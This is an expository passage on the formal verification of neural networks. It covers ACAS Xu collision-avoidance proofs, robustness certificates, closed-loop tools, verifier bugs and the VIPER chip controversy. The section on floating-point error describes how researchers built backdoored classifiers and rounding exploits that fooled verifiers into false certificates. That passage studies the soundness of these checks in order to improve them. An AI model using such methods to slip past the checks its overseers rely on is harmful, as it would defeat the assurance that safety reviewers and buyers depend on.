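The system has seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, its relative heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they are no longer vertically separated, and the previous advisory. It uses 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of that time, so each network needs only the other five inputs. Each network has six layers of 50 ReLUs and returns a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), a weak left or right turn of 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn of 3 degrees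 per second. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

Earlier assurance work relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues argued that these simulations could not rule out faults between the simulated points, and used their solver, Reluplex, to check ten properties.

| Property | Situation and required output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| φ₁ | Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | True of 41 networks, no answer for 4 |
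| φ₂ | Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | True of 1 network, false of 35 |
| φ₃ | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: some turn | True of all 42 tested |
| φ₄ | Intruder straight ahead, flying away more slowly than the drone: some turn | True of all 42 tested |
| φ₅ | Near intruder approaching from the left: strong right | True of the 1 tested |
| φ₆ | Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | True of the 1 tested |
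| φ₇ | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | No answer for the 1 tested |
| φ₈ | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | False of the 1 tested |
| φ₉ | Nearby intruder after "weak right": strong left | True of the 1 tested |
| φ₁₀ | Far-away intruder: "clear of conflict" | True of the 1 tested |

The two properties were false for different reasons. Katz and colleagues decided that the networks' behaviour on φ₂ was acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, so the property itself was wrong. The counterexample to φ₈ exposed a real fault in the network. Its output disagreed with the table, as simulations had also shown, and the developers planned to retrain it.

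φ₃ sounds most like a guarantee against collisions. It covers every input with

1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960,

where ρ is the distance in feet, θ and ψ are the direction and relative heading in radians, and the speeds are in feet per second. For all of these inputs, "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score, so the network advises a turn.

But at these speeds the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, and they meet within 0.93 seconds. In that time, a drone that makes a strong turn at 980 feet per second moves sideways by only about

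½ × 980 × 0.052 × 0.93² ≈ 22 feet,

where 0.052 is the turn rate in radians per second. A near mid-air collision means passing within 500 feet horizontally at the same height. When φ₃ applies, it is already too late for a turn to help, and the property does not even specify which way to turn. It is still a useful check for gross errors, since a network that advised no turn here would be badly wrong. Katz and colleagues knew that they had not shown that following the advice prevents collisions, and named that as future work.

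### Working backwards from a near-collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove the closed-loop property that a drone following the system's advice never has a near mid-air collision. They made assumptions that favour the system: the sensors are perfect, the drone obeys instantly and exactly, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight.

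Their method runs backwards in time:

1. Divide all near-collision states into small parts. The first grid had steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. This gave 4 positions, 11 drone speeds, 12 intruder speeds, 240 headings, 5 previous advisories and 2 kinds of vertical motion, or 1,267,200 parts.
2. For each part, calculate exactly which states could have led to it one second earlier.
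3. Round those earlier states to the grid and run the network on each one. Keep only the states for which the network gives the advice that leads to the near-collision.
4. Repeat until no states are left, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, which is beyond the system's range. In the second case, there is a complete path from a normal start to a near-collision.
5. Replay that start in the original system, without rounding. If the near-collision still happens, the counterexample is real. If not, make the grid finer and start again.

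Bak and Tran proved that this process must end with either a proof that the rounded system is safe or a real failure of the original one. The method only has to run the network, so it works for networks of any design.

The search found failures using the first and coarsest grid, usually in less than a minute, and replays confirmed that the original system failed too. In one case, the network advised a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the slow-flying drone could not get clear in time. In another, the drone was already moving away from the intruder's path when the network turned it back. In a third, the advice switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near-collision, just as the angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees.

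Since many failures involved a slow drone and a fast intruder, Bak and Tran tried the proof again with drone speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. It succeeded after 3.7 million cases and about 32 minutes. At 950 to 1,000 feet per second it failed again, and a finer grid produced a real near-collision at 964.1.

The successful proof has little practical value for this system. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026) gives the top speed in the ACAS Xu standards as 600 knots, or about 1,013 feet per second, so almost all of the proved range lies above it. The proof also applies only to the rounded system, and it checks the distance between the aircraft only once a second. Two aircraft approaching each other at 2,000 feet per second could cross the whole danger zone between checks.

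The failures do not show that the system is worse than having none. As Bak and Tran acknowledge, no such system can be safe against a faster intruder that manoeuvres to cause a collision, so evaluators compare the number of near-collisions with and without the system. But a system that does well on that measure can still cause a near-collision that would not otherwise have happened, as when the network turned the drone back towards the intruder.

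Bak and Tran also ran random simulations to see whether ordinary testing would have found the failures. When both aircraft flew level at the same height, each batch of 1.5 million simulations produced about 17 near-collisions. When the vertical separation was changing, the average was 0.07 per batch, so a single batch would most likely have found none. The simulations' starting points were spread evenly over the operating range, so these rates do not predict how often the system would fail in real traffic.

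ACAS Xu therefore supports both sides. The critics are right that the whole machine can fail seriously even when open-loop proofs about its controller are correct. But a formal closed-loop search found failures that testing would probably have missed, which supports requiring closed-loop analysis where it is feasible.

### Recognising a pedestrian

Proofs about a camera network are harder to connect with safety because nobody can state the desired property as a formula. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks (2017)*, a later paper by the developers of Reluplex, covers only properties that engineers can write as linear constraints on a network's inputs and outputs. φ₃ has this form because each of its conditions is a limit on a physical quantity. No one can write limits on pixel values that define a pedestrian, just as no one can for the dogs in Bollig's example.

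Researchers therefore usually prove local robustness around images that people have already labelled. Such a proof covers a tiny share of the possible inputs. Consider a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, with each of the 784 brightness values between 0 and 1. All possible images together form a cube with a volume of 1. If ε is 8/255, a certified ball (here, a box) covers at most 16/255 of each pixel's range, and its share of the cube is at most

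(16/255)⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁹⁴³.

Even a million such balls with no overlap would cover no more than 2 × 10⁻⁹³⁷ of the cube.

Supporters of robustness proofs can reply that almost all of the cube is random static, which no camera would record. Real images cluster in a minute part of it, near developers' training and test data, and the certified balls are in that part too. This is a good answer to the argument from volume. φ₃ is flawed for a reason other than its size, though it covers only about one part in 40 million of its networks' operating range.

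However, an image can be close to the data in this sense and still be outside every certified ball. Moving a handwritten digit one pixel to the side can change some pixels at its edges from black to white. That is a change of 1, about 32 times ε, so the new image is outside the ball around the original, even though any person would read the same digit. A pedestrian who takes a step changes the image much more.

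Mangal and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating verified robust accuracy on a fresh sample, though they defend robustness only as a minimum requirement. The sample may still leave out the kinds of pedestrians a car will encounter, and a robustness certificate alone doesn't show that the network's answer is correct.

Katz and colleagues also defined a global form of robustness, in which any two sufficiently similar inputs must receive similar scores. A verifier must analyse two copies of the network side by side to prove this, which they managed only for small networks.

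For a pedestrian detector, robustness proofs are relevant mainly to hazards that are small changes in pixel values, such as slight sensor noise or tampering too subtle to see. They give a regulator little evidence about whether the car will detect a child in the rain.

### Predicting when a bearing will wear out

Proofs are easier to connect with safety when a network's inputs are measurements and its output has a known meaning. EASA, the European aviation regulator, and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace studied a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in airborne equipment will last. Ground staff use the estimate to plan maintenance. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* (April 2023), formal methods and supporting statistical techniques provided evidence about the quality of the data and about the network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour. EASA also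 concluded that the tools needed to scale better and apply more widely.

Collins Aerospace turned the problem into a public benchmark with three networks of different sizes, which was still in use in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). It has three kinds of property:

- **Robustness:** small changes in the readings do not change the estimate much.
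- **Monotonicity:** the estimate moves in the expected direction when readings shift by 5 to 20 per cent. An engineer might require, for example, that stronger vibration never lengthens the predicted life.
- **If-then properties:** whenever the readings are within given ranges, the estimate is within an expected range.

The if-then properties are the most useful for safety. If the network overestimates the remaining life of a worn bearing, the bearing may stay in service too long. A proof that the estimate stays low for all readings typical of heavy wear would address that hazard. The other two kinds of property hold only around individual points. Kaulen and colleagues describe how a script picks these points at random from test data.

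An open-loop proof also leaves out less here than it does for a drone. The estimate goes to maintenance planners and does not steer anything, so each output does not quickly change the next input. Engineers still need evidence that the expected ranges are right for real bearings.

### What closed-loop tools can prove

ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition, tests tools on closed-loop properties of networks that do steer machines. A tool typically calculates a region containing every state the machine could reach from a given set of starting states. If that region never touches the unsafe states, the machine is safe for the period covered. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools did on 12 benchmarks. The table gives five examples.

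| Machine | Property | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Car with adaptive cruise control | Keeps a safe distance for 5 seconds after the car ahead slows suddenly | All four tools proved it, each in under 4 seconds |
| Quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) | Settles at a set height within 5 seconds | One tool proved it in 33 seconds and another in 58 minutes; a third could not |
| Aeroplane | Stays within limits on position and angle for 2 seconds | Three tools found violations |
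| Cart balancing a pole | Holds the pole upright in the middle of the track from 8 to 10 seconds | One tool proved it, after cutting the starting ranges to 40 per cent |
| Docking spacecraft | Obeys a speed limit that depends on distance, for 40 seconds | No tool settled it |

Keeping a safe distance is close to what a passenger would ask of a car, but the proofs of this property cover only short periods and narrow starting conditions. In the cruise-control example, each car's starting speed varies by less than 1 per cent.

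The results also depend on how the modellers describe the world outside the network. One benchmark tests a vertical collision-avoidance system on an aircraft that starts about 130 feet above an intruder and is descending towards it. The property requires the two aircraft to stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for the first 10 seconds. When the descent rate was 22.5 feet per second, the tools proved the property if the pilot always chose the middle of the allowed accelerations, but found a violation if the pilot always chose the worst. Even that violation is not a near-collision, because the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from meeting horizontally.

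Timing can matter as much as the pilot's behaviour. One of the tools, immrax, assumes that a network adjusts its commands continuously, while the benchmarks specify updates at fixed intervals. With continuous control, a pendulum violated a property that the other three tools had proved for the fixed-interval version. A standard that requires closed-loop proofs would therefore also have to require evidence that the model matches the machine.

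Network size still limits verification. No network in the competition had more than 1,000 neurons or five hidden layers, and the set of solved problems was essentially the same as in 2025. For one navigation robot, the tool CORA needed 412 seconds to verify a controller trained in the ordinary way, but only 2.3 seconds to verify one that its developers had trained to be robust.

### Checking a network against its table

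Christensen and colleagues, most of them at the German Aerospace Center, approach collision avoidance differently. They have a table of correct answers and want a smaller system that reproduces them. They run the network on every entry in the table and, wherever its answer is wrong, store the correct one in a list they call a safety net. In flight, the system rounds the sensor readings to the nearest entry and checks the list. It uses the network's answer only if the list has no correction for that entry.

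The table has finitely many entries, so checking them all amounts to a proof. The combined system matches the table at every entry even if the network is poor, because a worse network only makes the list longer. Christensen and colleagues argue that this meets several of EASA's proposed objectives for machine learning more strongly than statistical evidence could.

They tested the method on simplified, open-source versions of the horizontal and vertical systems.

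| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Entries checked | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Average share the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Combined size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

A system based only on tables would need at least 4 GiB of memory, while one current flight computer has 512 MB. Computing each answer took less than 0.1 milliseconds on a workstation, and the system needs only one answer per second.

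The guarantee does not cover readings between the entries in the same way. The original system interpolates between entries, while the safety net rounds to one of them, so the two can give different advice. Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier safety net, from 2021, that avoided this gap. Its developers divided part of the input space into 304,000 boxes, used verifiers to check the network over each whole box, and stored the table's answers for boxes where the check failed, but they kept both aircraft at fixed speeds.

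The 2026 version also fixes both speeds at 200 feet per second, which excludes the combination of a slow drone and a fast intruder that caused many of the failures Bak and Tran found. A table for the full range of ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion entries for each network, compared with 53,792 in the simplified version.

More basically, even a perfect copy of a table is only as safe as the table. Bak and Tran studied the networks rather than the table, so their results do not show which failures came from the compression and which from the original design. They suggested that the slow drone might have escaped if the system had started giving advice at a greater distance. If the fault lies in the system's range, a safety net would reproduce it exactly. Engineers would need a separate closed-loop analysis of the table, and could then use the safety net to show that the compressed system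 gives the same advice.

### Where a proof addresses the hazard

The best candidates for proofs are networks with a few physical inputs and an independent standard for the right answer, such as a table or an agreed range of estimates. If the network only informs a later human decision, as with the bearings, an open-loop property can cover much of the hazard. If the network steers a machine, the property should describe what the machine does, and engineers need a credible model of how the machine moves.

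A network's size and input type are not enough to determine which property should be proved. Each ACAS Xu network has only 300 neurons and five physical inputs, so it would fall under the illustrative clause for small networks. If the hazard analysis had identified only the need to turn when an intruder is straight ahead, the developer could have met the clause's proof requirement with φ₃. For a controller like this, drafters would do better to require a closed-loop proof over the whole operating range, or a record of the conditions under which the proof fails.

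## Whether a proof holds for the network that is deployed

A proof can address the right hazard and still not apply to the product. Verifiers treat a network as an exact formula, but the product computes with rounded numbers on particular hardware, and engineers may later change the network file. The verifier may also have bugs.

### Rounding and the order of operations

Most networks run in single precision, a 32-bit number format that keeps about seven significant digits. Just above 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, it can represent only even whole numbers. Suppose a computer works out

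2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴

from left to right. In single precision it rounds the first sum back down to 2²⁴ and ends with 0. In double precision, which uses 64 bits, it gets 1. The order matters too, because single precision also gives 1 if the computer does the subtraction before adding the 1.

A neuron may add up hundreds of products, and the developer often does not control the order. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* attributes this to processors that split sums between parallel units, software libraries that switch algorithms depending on the workload, and optimisers that merge layers to save time. ONNX, the usual file format for exchanging networks, does not record the order of operations, so the same file can give slightly different outputs on different machines.

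Rounding can make a proven property fail, even in the two-input network from the hand proof, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). In exact arithmetic, y > 0 whenever x₂ > 0. But if x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 10⁻⁸, single precision rounds both the sum and the difference to 1, and y comes out as 0. Rounding doesn't break the property that y is at least −0.5, because the true minimum is 0 and rounding errors on numbers of this size are only about 10⁻⁷. Rounding therefore matters when a network satisfies a property by a very small margin, or when something makes the errors much larger.

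### Certificates that fail on a real machine

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, were the first to exploit this gap systematically. Working with image classifiers, they adjusted the brightness of an ordinary image until MIPVerify, a complete verifier, could only just prove the network robust around it. They then searched near the weakest point of the proof and found images inside the certified radius that the running network labelled differently. They also tested five ways of computing the same type of layer. Each had its own pattern of numerical errors, so an attacker would need to search separately for each.

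In that attack, the network is fixed and the attacker chooses only the inputs. An attacker who also supplies the network has an easier task. Jia and Rinard built networks that made CROWN, an incomplete verifier, give wrong results. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues built networks with a backdoor, hidden behaviour that an attacker can switch on, and a complete verifier failed to detect it. According to Szász and colleagues, that attack exploits rounding in the verifier's optimisation software. When they repeated the attack, it worked in three of the eight set-ups that returned a result.

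Szász and colleagues argue that better arithmetic inside the verifier would not be enough. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its limits always contain the output of the exact network, and practically sound if they always contain whatever the deployed network might output. For example, suppose a verifier computes the sum above using interval arithmetic in single precision and rounds its limits outwards for safety. If it does the subtraction first, it gets limits of 1 and 1, which contain the exact answer but not the 0 that a machine adding from left to right outputs. If the verifier follows the machine's order, it gets limits of 0 and 2, which contain both answers.

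Szász and colleagues proved that this holds in general. Interval arithmetic is practically sound if the machine always uses one known order and the verifier copies that order and the machine's precision. If the machine may use any order, there are sums for which the verifier's limits exclude a possible output. More elaborate methods, including those behind CROWN, reduce to interval arithmetic on such sums, so they have the same weakness. The verifier could look for the order that gives the most extreme result, but Szász and colleagues suspect that finding it is NP-hard, and they proved that sorting the numbers from largest to smallest does not always find it.

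To test real verification tools, researchers modified a network that recognises handwritten digits so that it misbehaved only at a certain numerical precision or when numbers were added in certain orders. Its accuracy was 98.11 per cent in settings that did not trigger the misbehaviour and 0.11 per cent in settings that did. For one version, processing ten images at a time instead of one on the same graphics processor was enough to switch between the two.

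They then ran eight verifiers in ten set-ups, including MIPVerify and several relatives of CROWN, on 100 images. All ten set-ups missed the backdoor that depended on precision and the hardest of the three that depended on order. Six missed the one of middle difficulty, and all ten caught the easiest. The hardest one never switched on in any of the eight computing environments they tried, so missing it shows a gap in the guarantee rather than a failure observed in use.

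### Accident and sabotage

These attacks show that a certificate for the exact network does not protect a buyer from a dishonest supplier, but they don't show how often rounding invalidates certificates for networks that nobody has tampered with. The best evidence on that comes from *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, in which Murray (2026) tested three image classifiers before and after sabotaging them.

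For the ordinary networks, Murray searched within the usual radius of every certified test image for another valid image that the network labelled differently, and found none. False certificates existed only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter in practice, and at specially constructed inputs.

Murray then altered the weights so that large numbers cancelled out in exact arithmetic but left rounding errors behind. This made the errors about a million times larger and barely changed the networks' accuracy. The certifier, which assumed exact arithmetic, still issued certificates much as before. The same kind of search now proved 24, 204 and 370 certificates false for the three networks, or between 0.25 and 7.9 per cent of each network's certificates. These are minimums, since the search could miss false certificates.

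Another comparison suggests that accidental failures are rare. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* describes translating competition problems into C code that uses 32-bit numbers. Verifiers had disproved 208 of the properties, and their counterexamples still worked in the code for all but two. Although this comparison tested disproofs rather than proofs, it shows that rounding seldom changed the answer.

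Three image classifiers are not much evidence for a general rule. Murray's certifier is also conservative, which leaves room for rounding errors, whereas a complete verifier can prove properties that hold by very small margins. When Murray ran the networks in 16-bit arithmetic, which many AI chips use to save time and power, the false certificates appeared at radii thousands of times larger, up to about 0.009, compared with the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3 for these networks.

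How much a standard needs to address rounding therefore depends on who supplies the network. A manufacturer that trains its own controller in single precision and proves a property with a wide margin faces little risk from rounding, but a company that downloads a network and accepts it because a verifier approved it is vulnerable to sabotage. Requiring certificates as a condition of sale would also give dishonest suppliers a stronger motive to cheat.

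### Bugs in the verifier

A programming mistake can cause a verification tool to report a false proof without any attack. Such mistakes are hard to notice because a false claim of proof looks the same as a true one unless somebody finds a counterexample. When only one tool claims to have proved a difficult property, people may not know whether to believe it.

To check verifiers, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench*, a set of test problems with known answers. They trained 26 small networks to be robust almost everywhere except at planted counterexamples, and kept the 206 counterexamples that strong adversarial attacks could not find. Because each of the resulting problems has a known counterexample, any verifier that claims to prove one must be wrong.

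Three of the four verifiers tested gave false results. Two were α,β-CROWN, the repeated winner of the annual competition, and NeuralSAT. On one network, both wrongly reported robustness around all nine inputs that had a planted counterexample nearby. The fault was in how the software handled a layer that averages small patches of an image. It treated the distance between patches as always equal to their width, and computed wrong bounds without warning when the two differed. The developers have since fixed it. The 2023 version of a third tool, Marabou, gave false results on 29 of 30 problems across three networks. Its developers suspected that the link to an outside solver was at fault, but did not know the exact cause.

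α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed together because they share the library that contained the mistake. A regulator who required two verifiers to agree would have gained nothing from this pair. A rule that relies on agreement should therefore require tools that do not share their core code.

No verifier made a false claim on the 16 networks built only from fully connected and convolutional layers with ReLUs. This is reassuring for small controllers, which usually have this form, but it suggests that a standard should be more cautious about proofs for newer kinds of layer. Kaulen and colleagues report that the 2025 competition included problems of this kind, so developers now have a regular check.

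Simpler certification programs can have serious mistakes too. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) examined a program by Klas Leino and colleagues that uses the fast Lipschitz check Mangal and colleagues recommend. They found it could badly underestimate a network's sensitivity if some of the weights were very small. When they rescaled the weights of an ordinary digit classifier to exploit this, the program reported a verified robust accuracy of 98.42 per cent on 10,000 images. Attacks then disproved 8,682 of the certificates. A supplier would have to arrange such weights on purpose, but the cause was an ordinary bug, and correcting the code removes the problem.

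### Changes after the proof

A proof applies to one set of weights. Developers often compress a network before installing it, for example by quantization, which replaces its weights with less precise numbers, such as 8-bit integers. The compressed network computes a different function, so the developer has to verify it separately or prove that its outputs stay close enough to the original's. Retraining the network on new data also changes the weights.

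Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, tested whether a retrained network with the same design and accuracy is about as robust as the old one. They used a mild form of retraining, training ten networks on the same handwritten digits and changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. They then gave α,β-CROWN five minutes to prove each network robust around each of 100 images. They repeated the experiment with networks that detect frost in photographs of the surface of Mars.

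| | Digits | Mars frost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of accuracy, in percentage points | 0.057 | 0.198 |
| Radius at which certified robustness varied most | 0.007 | 0.0009 |
| Average share of images certified at that radius | 54.3% | 39.1% |
| Standard deviation of that share, in percentage points | 28.9 | 11.8 |

The digit networks were almost equally accurate, but the certified share differed by as much as 83 percentage points between the best and the worst. Accuracy is therefore a very poor guide to whether a proof will still hold after retraining.

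The figures partly reflect the choice of radius. Differences between networks are greatest at intermediate radii, because nearly every network would pass at a very small radius and fail at a large one. Le and Cao also counted only what the verifier could prove in five minutes, so some of the networks may have been equally robust but harder to verify, though the consequence is the same for a developer who must supply a proof.

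Le and Cao object to training several networks and picking the one with the best result. They split the 100 images into halves and checked whether the networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. The correlation was at least 0.966 for digits but as low as 0.311 for Mars frost, though chance may explain some of that with only 50 images in each half. This is a good objection to scores based on a sample of images, and a standard could meet it by requiring a fresh sample after the developer has chosen the network. The objection doesn't apply to a proof that covers a controller's whole operating range, because the number of networks the developer trained doesn't affect the proof's validity.

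### How far the remedies have come

The most direct protection against verifier bugs is to have a separate, simpler program check the proof. Marabou can write out its proofs for this purpose, for several kinds of activation. Its original checker also used rounded arithmetic, so researchers wrote another that uses exact numbers. They wrote it in Imandra, a language that let them prove the checker correct. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* reports that this made checking slower. As of 2025, the paper did not describe α,β-CROWN as producing such proofs. Even a correctly checked proof from Marabou applies to the network computed in exact arithmetic, not to the deployed network, which rounds.

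Tobler and colleagues instead proved their certifier's own code correct. They wrote it in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in tool that checks mathematical proofs about the code. The program calculates a Lipschitz constant L for the gap between two labels' scores, and certifies an input at radius ε if the gap between the highest score and each of the others is greater than

L · ε.

Earlier programs estimated L by a method that approaches the true value from below, which can make a network look more robust than it is. The Dafny program avoids this by approaching the value from above. On digits, it still certified almost as many test images as the unverified program, 95.74 per cent compared with 95.76 per cent.

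The program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without added constants, and its proof assumes some standard mathematical facts. Calculating L took 20 minutes for a network that recognises clothing and hours for one that classifies small colour photographs. The program works in exact fractions, but it assumes that the network does too, and this method issued Murray's false certificates.

Murray's own certifier closes that gap by requiring the difference in scores to be greater than

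L · ε + E,

where E limits how much rounding could change the difference anywhere within the radius. If L is 2, ε is 0.3 and E is 0.01, the gap has to exceed 0.61 instead of 0.6. The certifier rejected every certificate that Murray had shown to be false, and on the sabotaged networks it issued none at all at the usual radii. Measuring a network's rounding errors before deployment can make E smaller.

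| Share of test images certified | Digits | Clothing | Colour photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assuming exact arithmetic | 95.74% | 83.65% | 46.12% |
| Allowing for rounding | 95.50% | 82.16% | 18.90% |
| Allowing for rounding, with measurements | 95.65% | 82.98% | 32.95% |

Allowing for rounding slightly reduced the number of images the method could certify on the two simpler tasks, and reduced it much more on the third. In double precision there was no reduction, but in 16-bit arithmetic the method could not certify any images. Murray checked the theory with Rocq, a program for verifying mathematical proofs, but did not prove the certifier's Python code correct. The theory also assumes standard rounding rules, which some hardware and software do not follow exactly.

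Another remedy is to use fixed-point arithmetic in the product. Every number then has a set number of digits after the point, so the rounding error has a known limit. Integer sums also come out the same in any order unless they overflow. Szász and colleagues consider this a promising route to practical soundness, and Jia and Rinard also recommend quantized networks. The developer then needs a verifier designed for integers, because the mainstream tools are designed for real numbers.

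The most ambitious remedy is to verify the deployed code itself, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code, which included networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, a tool gave the right answer for 11 per cent, gave a wrong one for 3 per cent, and did not settle the rest, so about one definite answer in five was wrong. The tools could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. They have improved unevenly over the years, but a standard could not yet rely on them.

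For small controllers, developers can avoid much of the problem by fixing the hardware, the software version and the order of operations, and using a verifier that follows the same order. They can also prove a stricter limit than safety requires, leaving a margin larger than any possible rounding error. If the controller accepts only a finite list of inputs, as in the collision-avoidance system with a safety net, engineers can run every input on the flight computer itself. This tests the rounding along with everything else the computer does, and needs no verifier.

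## How the words "formally verified" have been used and understood

A developer can have a valid proof about the deployed network and still mislead people by describing it loosely. Opponents of compulsory proofs expect this because few buyers will read the theorem behind the words "formally verified". The best-documented case is VIPER, a microprocessor that went on sale in Britain in the late 1980s as mathematically proved.

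### A chip with an unfinished proof

John Cullyer, John Kershaw and Clive Pygott designed VIPER at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a British Ministry of Defence laboratory. They intended it for uses such as civil aviation and nuclear plant control, and kept it simple so that people could reason about it. It had few instructions and stopped whenever it detected an error.

According to MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, the methods of the 1980s could not link the circuit to its specification in one step. The team therefore planned a chain of proofs through four descriptions, each more detailed than the one before:

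- The top-level specification defines the effect of each instruction.
- The major-state machine breaks each instruction into stages.
- The block model describes the main components, such as the arithmetic unit.
- The gate-level design is detailed enough to make chips from.

Cullyer linked the first two by hand in three weeks. RSRE then hired Avra Cohn, of the University of Cambridge, to redo the work with HOL, a theorem-proving program that makes every logical step explicit. Cohn found mistakes in the major-state description that invalidated Cullyer's proof. One mistake applied the check for illegal instructions to the previous instruction instead of the one just fetched. Cohn's proof of the corrected version took six months and more than a million steps.

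The chips did not have these mistakes, probably because the manufacturers worked from different documents. This was good for users, but it also showed that the proof was only loosely connected to the chips.

Cohn next tried to link the specification to the block model, and stopped in 1988 after more than 7 million steps. By then Cohn had worked out what the block model did, but had not proved that this matched the specification.

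For the last link, from the block model to the gates, RSRE relied on a simulation method it called "intelligent exhaustion". If one input of an AND gate is 0, the output is 0 whatever the other input is, so a single run with the second input marked "unknown" covers two cases. The method works badly for arithmetic. The number of runs needed to check the carry from an n-bit adder grows in proportion to

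2ⁿ⁺²,

which is 64 for 4 bits and about 17 billion for 32 bits. RSRE therefore checked the 32-bit arithmetic unit as eight 4-bit slices and used ordinary engineering arguments for the whole.

| Link in the chain | Evidence | Status in 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Specification to major-state machine | Machine-checked proof | Complete, but did not examine the arithmetic |
| Specification to block model | More than 7 million steps of machine-checked analysis | Unfinished |
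| Block model to gates | Simulation with more than 6,000 input patterns | No proof that the patterns covered every case |
| Gates to physical chip | Tests, and production by two manufacturers | Beyond mathematical proof |

### How the claim grew

In its main technical account, written at the end of 1986, RSRE said it had used formal methods "to prove that gate-level realizations conform" to the specification. According to MacKenzie, the same paper made clear that part of the proof was unfinished. Charter Technologies, a small firm with a licence to sell VIPER products, then advertised "a proof that the chip conforms" to its specification, although the proof concerned the design and not the manufactured chip. The technical press went further and reported that mathematicians' methods had shown the chip to be free of design faults.

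Cohn, in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, objected to these advertisements. A proof can only cover written descriptions of a chip and of its designer's intentions, not the chip or the intentions themselves. Calling a chip "verified" also means little without saying how detailed those descriptions were. In the one completed proof, both descriptions used the same expression for the arithmetic unit, so the proof would have succeeded even if VIPER could not add. The specification also left out what happens when an operator resets the chip or its memory fails to respond, although both mattered for safety.

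Cohn doubted that a design verified only at this abstract level was yet significantly safer for very hazardous uses than any other. Cohn supported more research on verification, but wanted every claim to list the features it did not cover, the level of detail it reached and any assumptions about normal operation. Otherwise the word "verified" could create "a false sense of security".

NASA commissioned its own review, Brock and Hunt's *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (1991), which found further gaps. The formal specification did not mention signed numbers, so a programmer could not use it to prove that VIPER would add 2 and −3 correctly. RSRE had also translated the block model by hand between two languages with no formal link between them. Brock and Hunt concluded that VIPER had been "extensively simulated and informally checked" but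 not formally verified.

Their employer was developing a verified processor of its own, and they compared VIPER unfavourably with it throughout. But Cohn had independently reached a similar conclusion about the gates, and Cullyer repeatedly wrote "agreed" in the margins of a draft.

Kershaw, the project leader, replied in the review's foreword, accepting that the proof was incomplete in several areas of arithmetic and that nobody could strictly claim a "proof" of any physical device. The team was still confident in the chip because of careful informal argument, simulation and tests. It had also replaced intelligent exhaustion, which Kershaw thought relied too much on human diligence, with a new analysis program. In August 1989 this program confirmed the low-level design of the latest VIPER, apart from some comparison circuits that were too large for it.

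### The dispute with Charter

The people who had relied on the claim were more concerned. A July 1990 *Computer Weekly* article, which Windley (1990) reposted in *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS*, reported that the chip's first commercial user, Teknis, was threatening to sue. Teknis, an Australian company, had spent 18 months building a control system for railway signals and crossings around the chip. Charter complained that it had not seen Cohn's findings until mid-1989, a year after RSRE received them. The ministry called the matter one of "interpretation of the words".

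Charter sued the ministry in the High Court in January 1991, alleging among other things that the claim of proof was a misrepresentation. The ministry contested this. Hansard (1991) records that in May a defence minister told Parliament there was "debate among theoreticians" about whether VIPER was proved, but that it was still the best microprocessor design available for safety-critical uses. The minister added that no safety-critical system under the ministry's control was using it.

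Charter went into liquidation before the case reached court, so no judge ruled on what counts as a proof. Martyn Thomas, who ran the software company Praxis, later defended the ministry's usage. He argued that if only fully formal proofs count, most of mathematics is unproved, because mathematicians normally persuade each other with shorter, less formal arguments. In a standard of April 1991, the ministry itself distinguished a "formal proof", in which every step follows by fixed rules, from a "rigorous argument" of the kind found in scientific journals, and preferred formal proof.

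VIPER is strong evidence that sellers and journalists will overstate a proof, but much weaker evidence that overstatement makes systems dangerous. MacKenzie reports that nobody had found a bug in the chips, and the designers had not relied on the proof alone. They also added error-checking circuits and had two firms make the chip by different processes. The word "proof" persuaded few buyers, and most preferred familiar processors with known bugs to a slow new one. The damage was commercial, although MacKenzie's account suggests that VIPER would have sold poorly anyway.

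### Where verified software has failed

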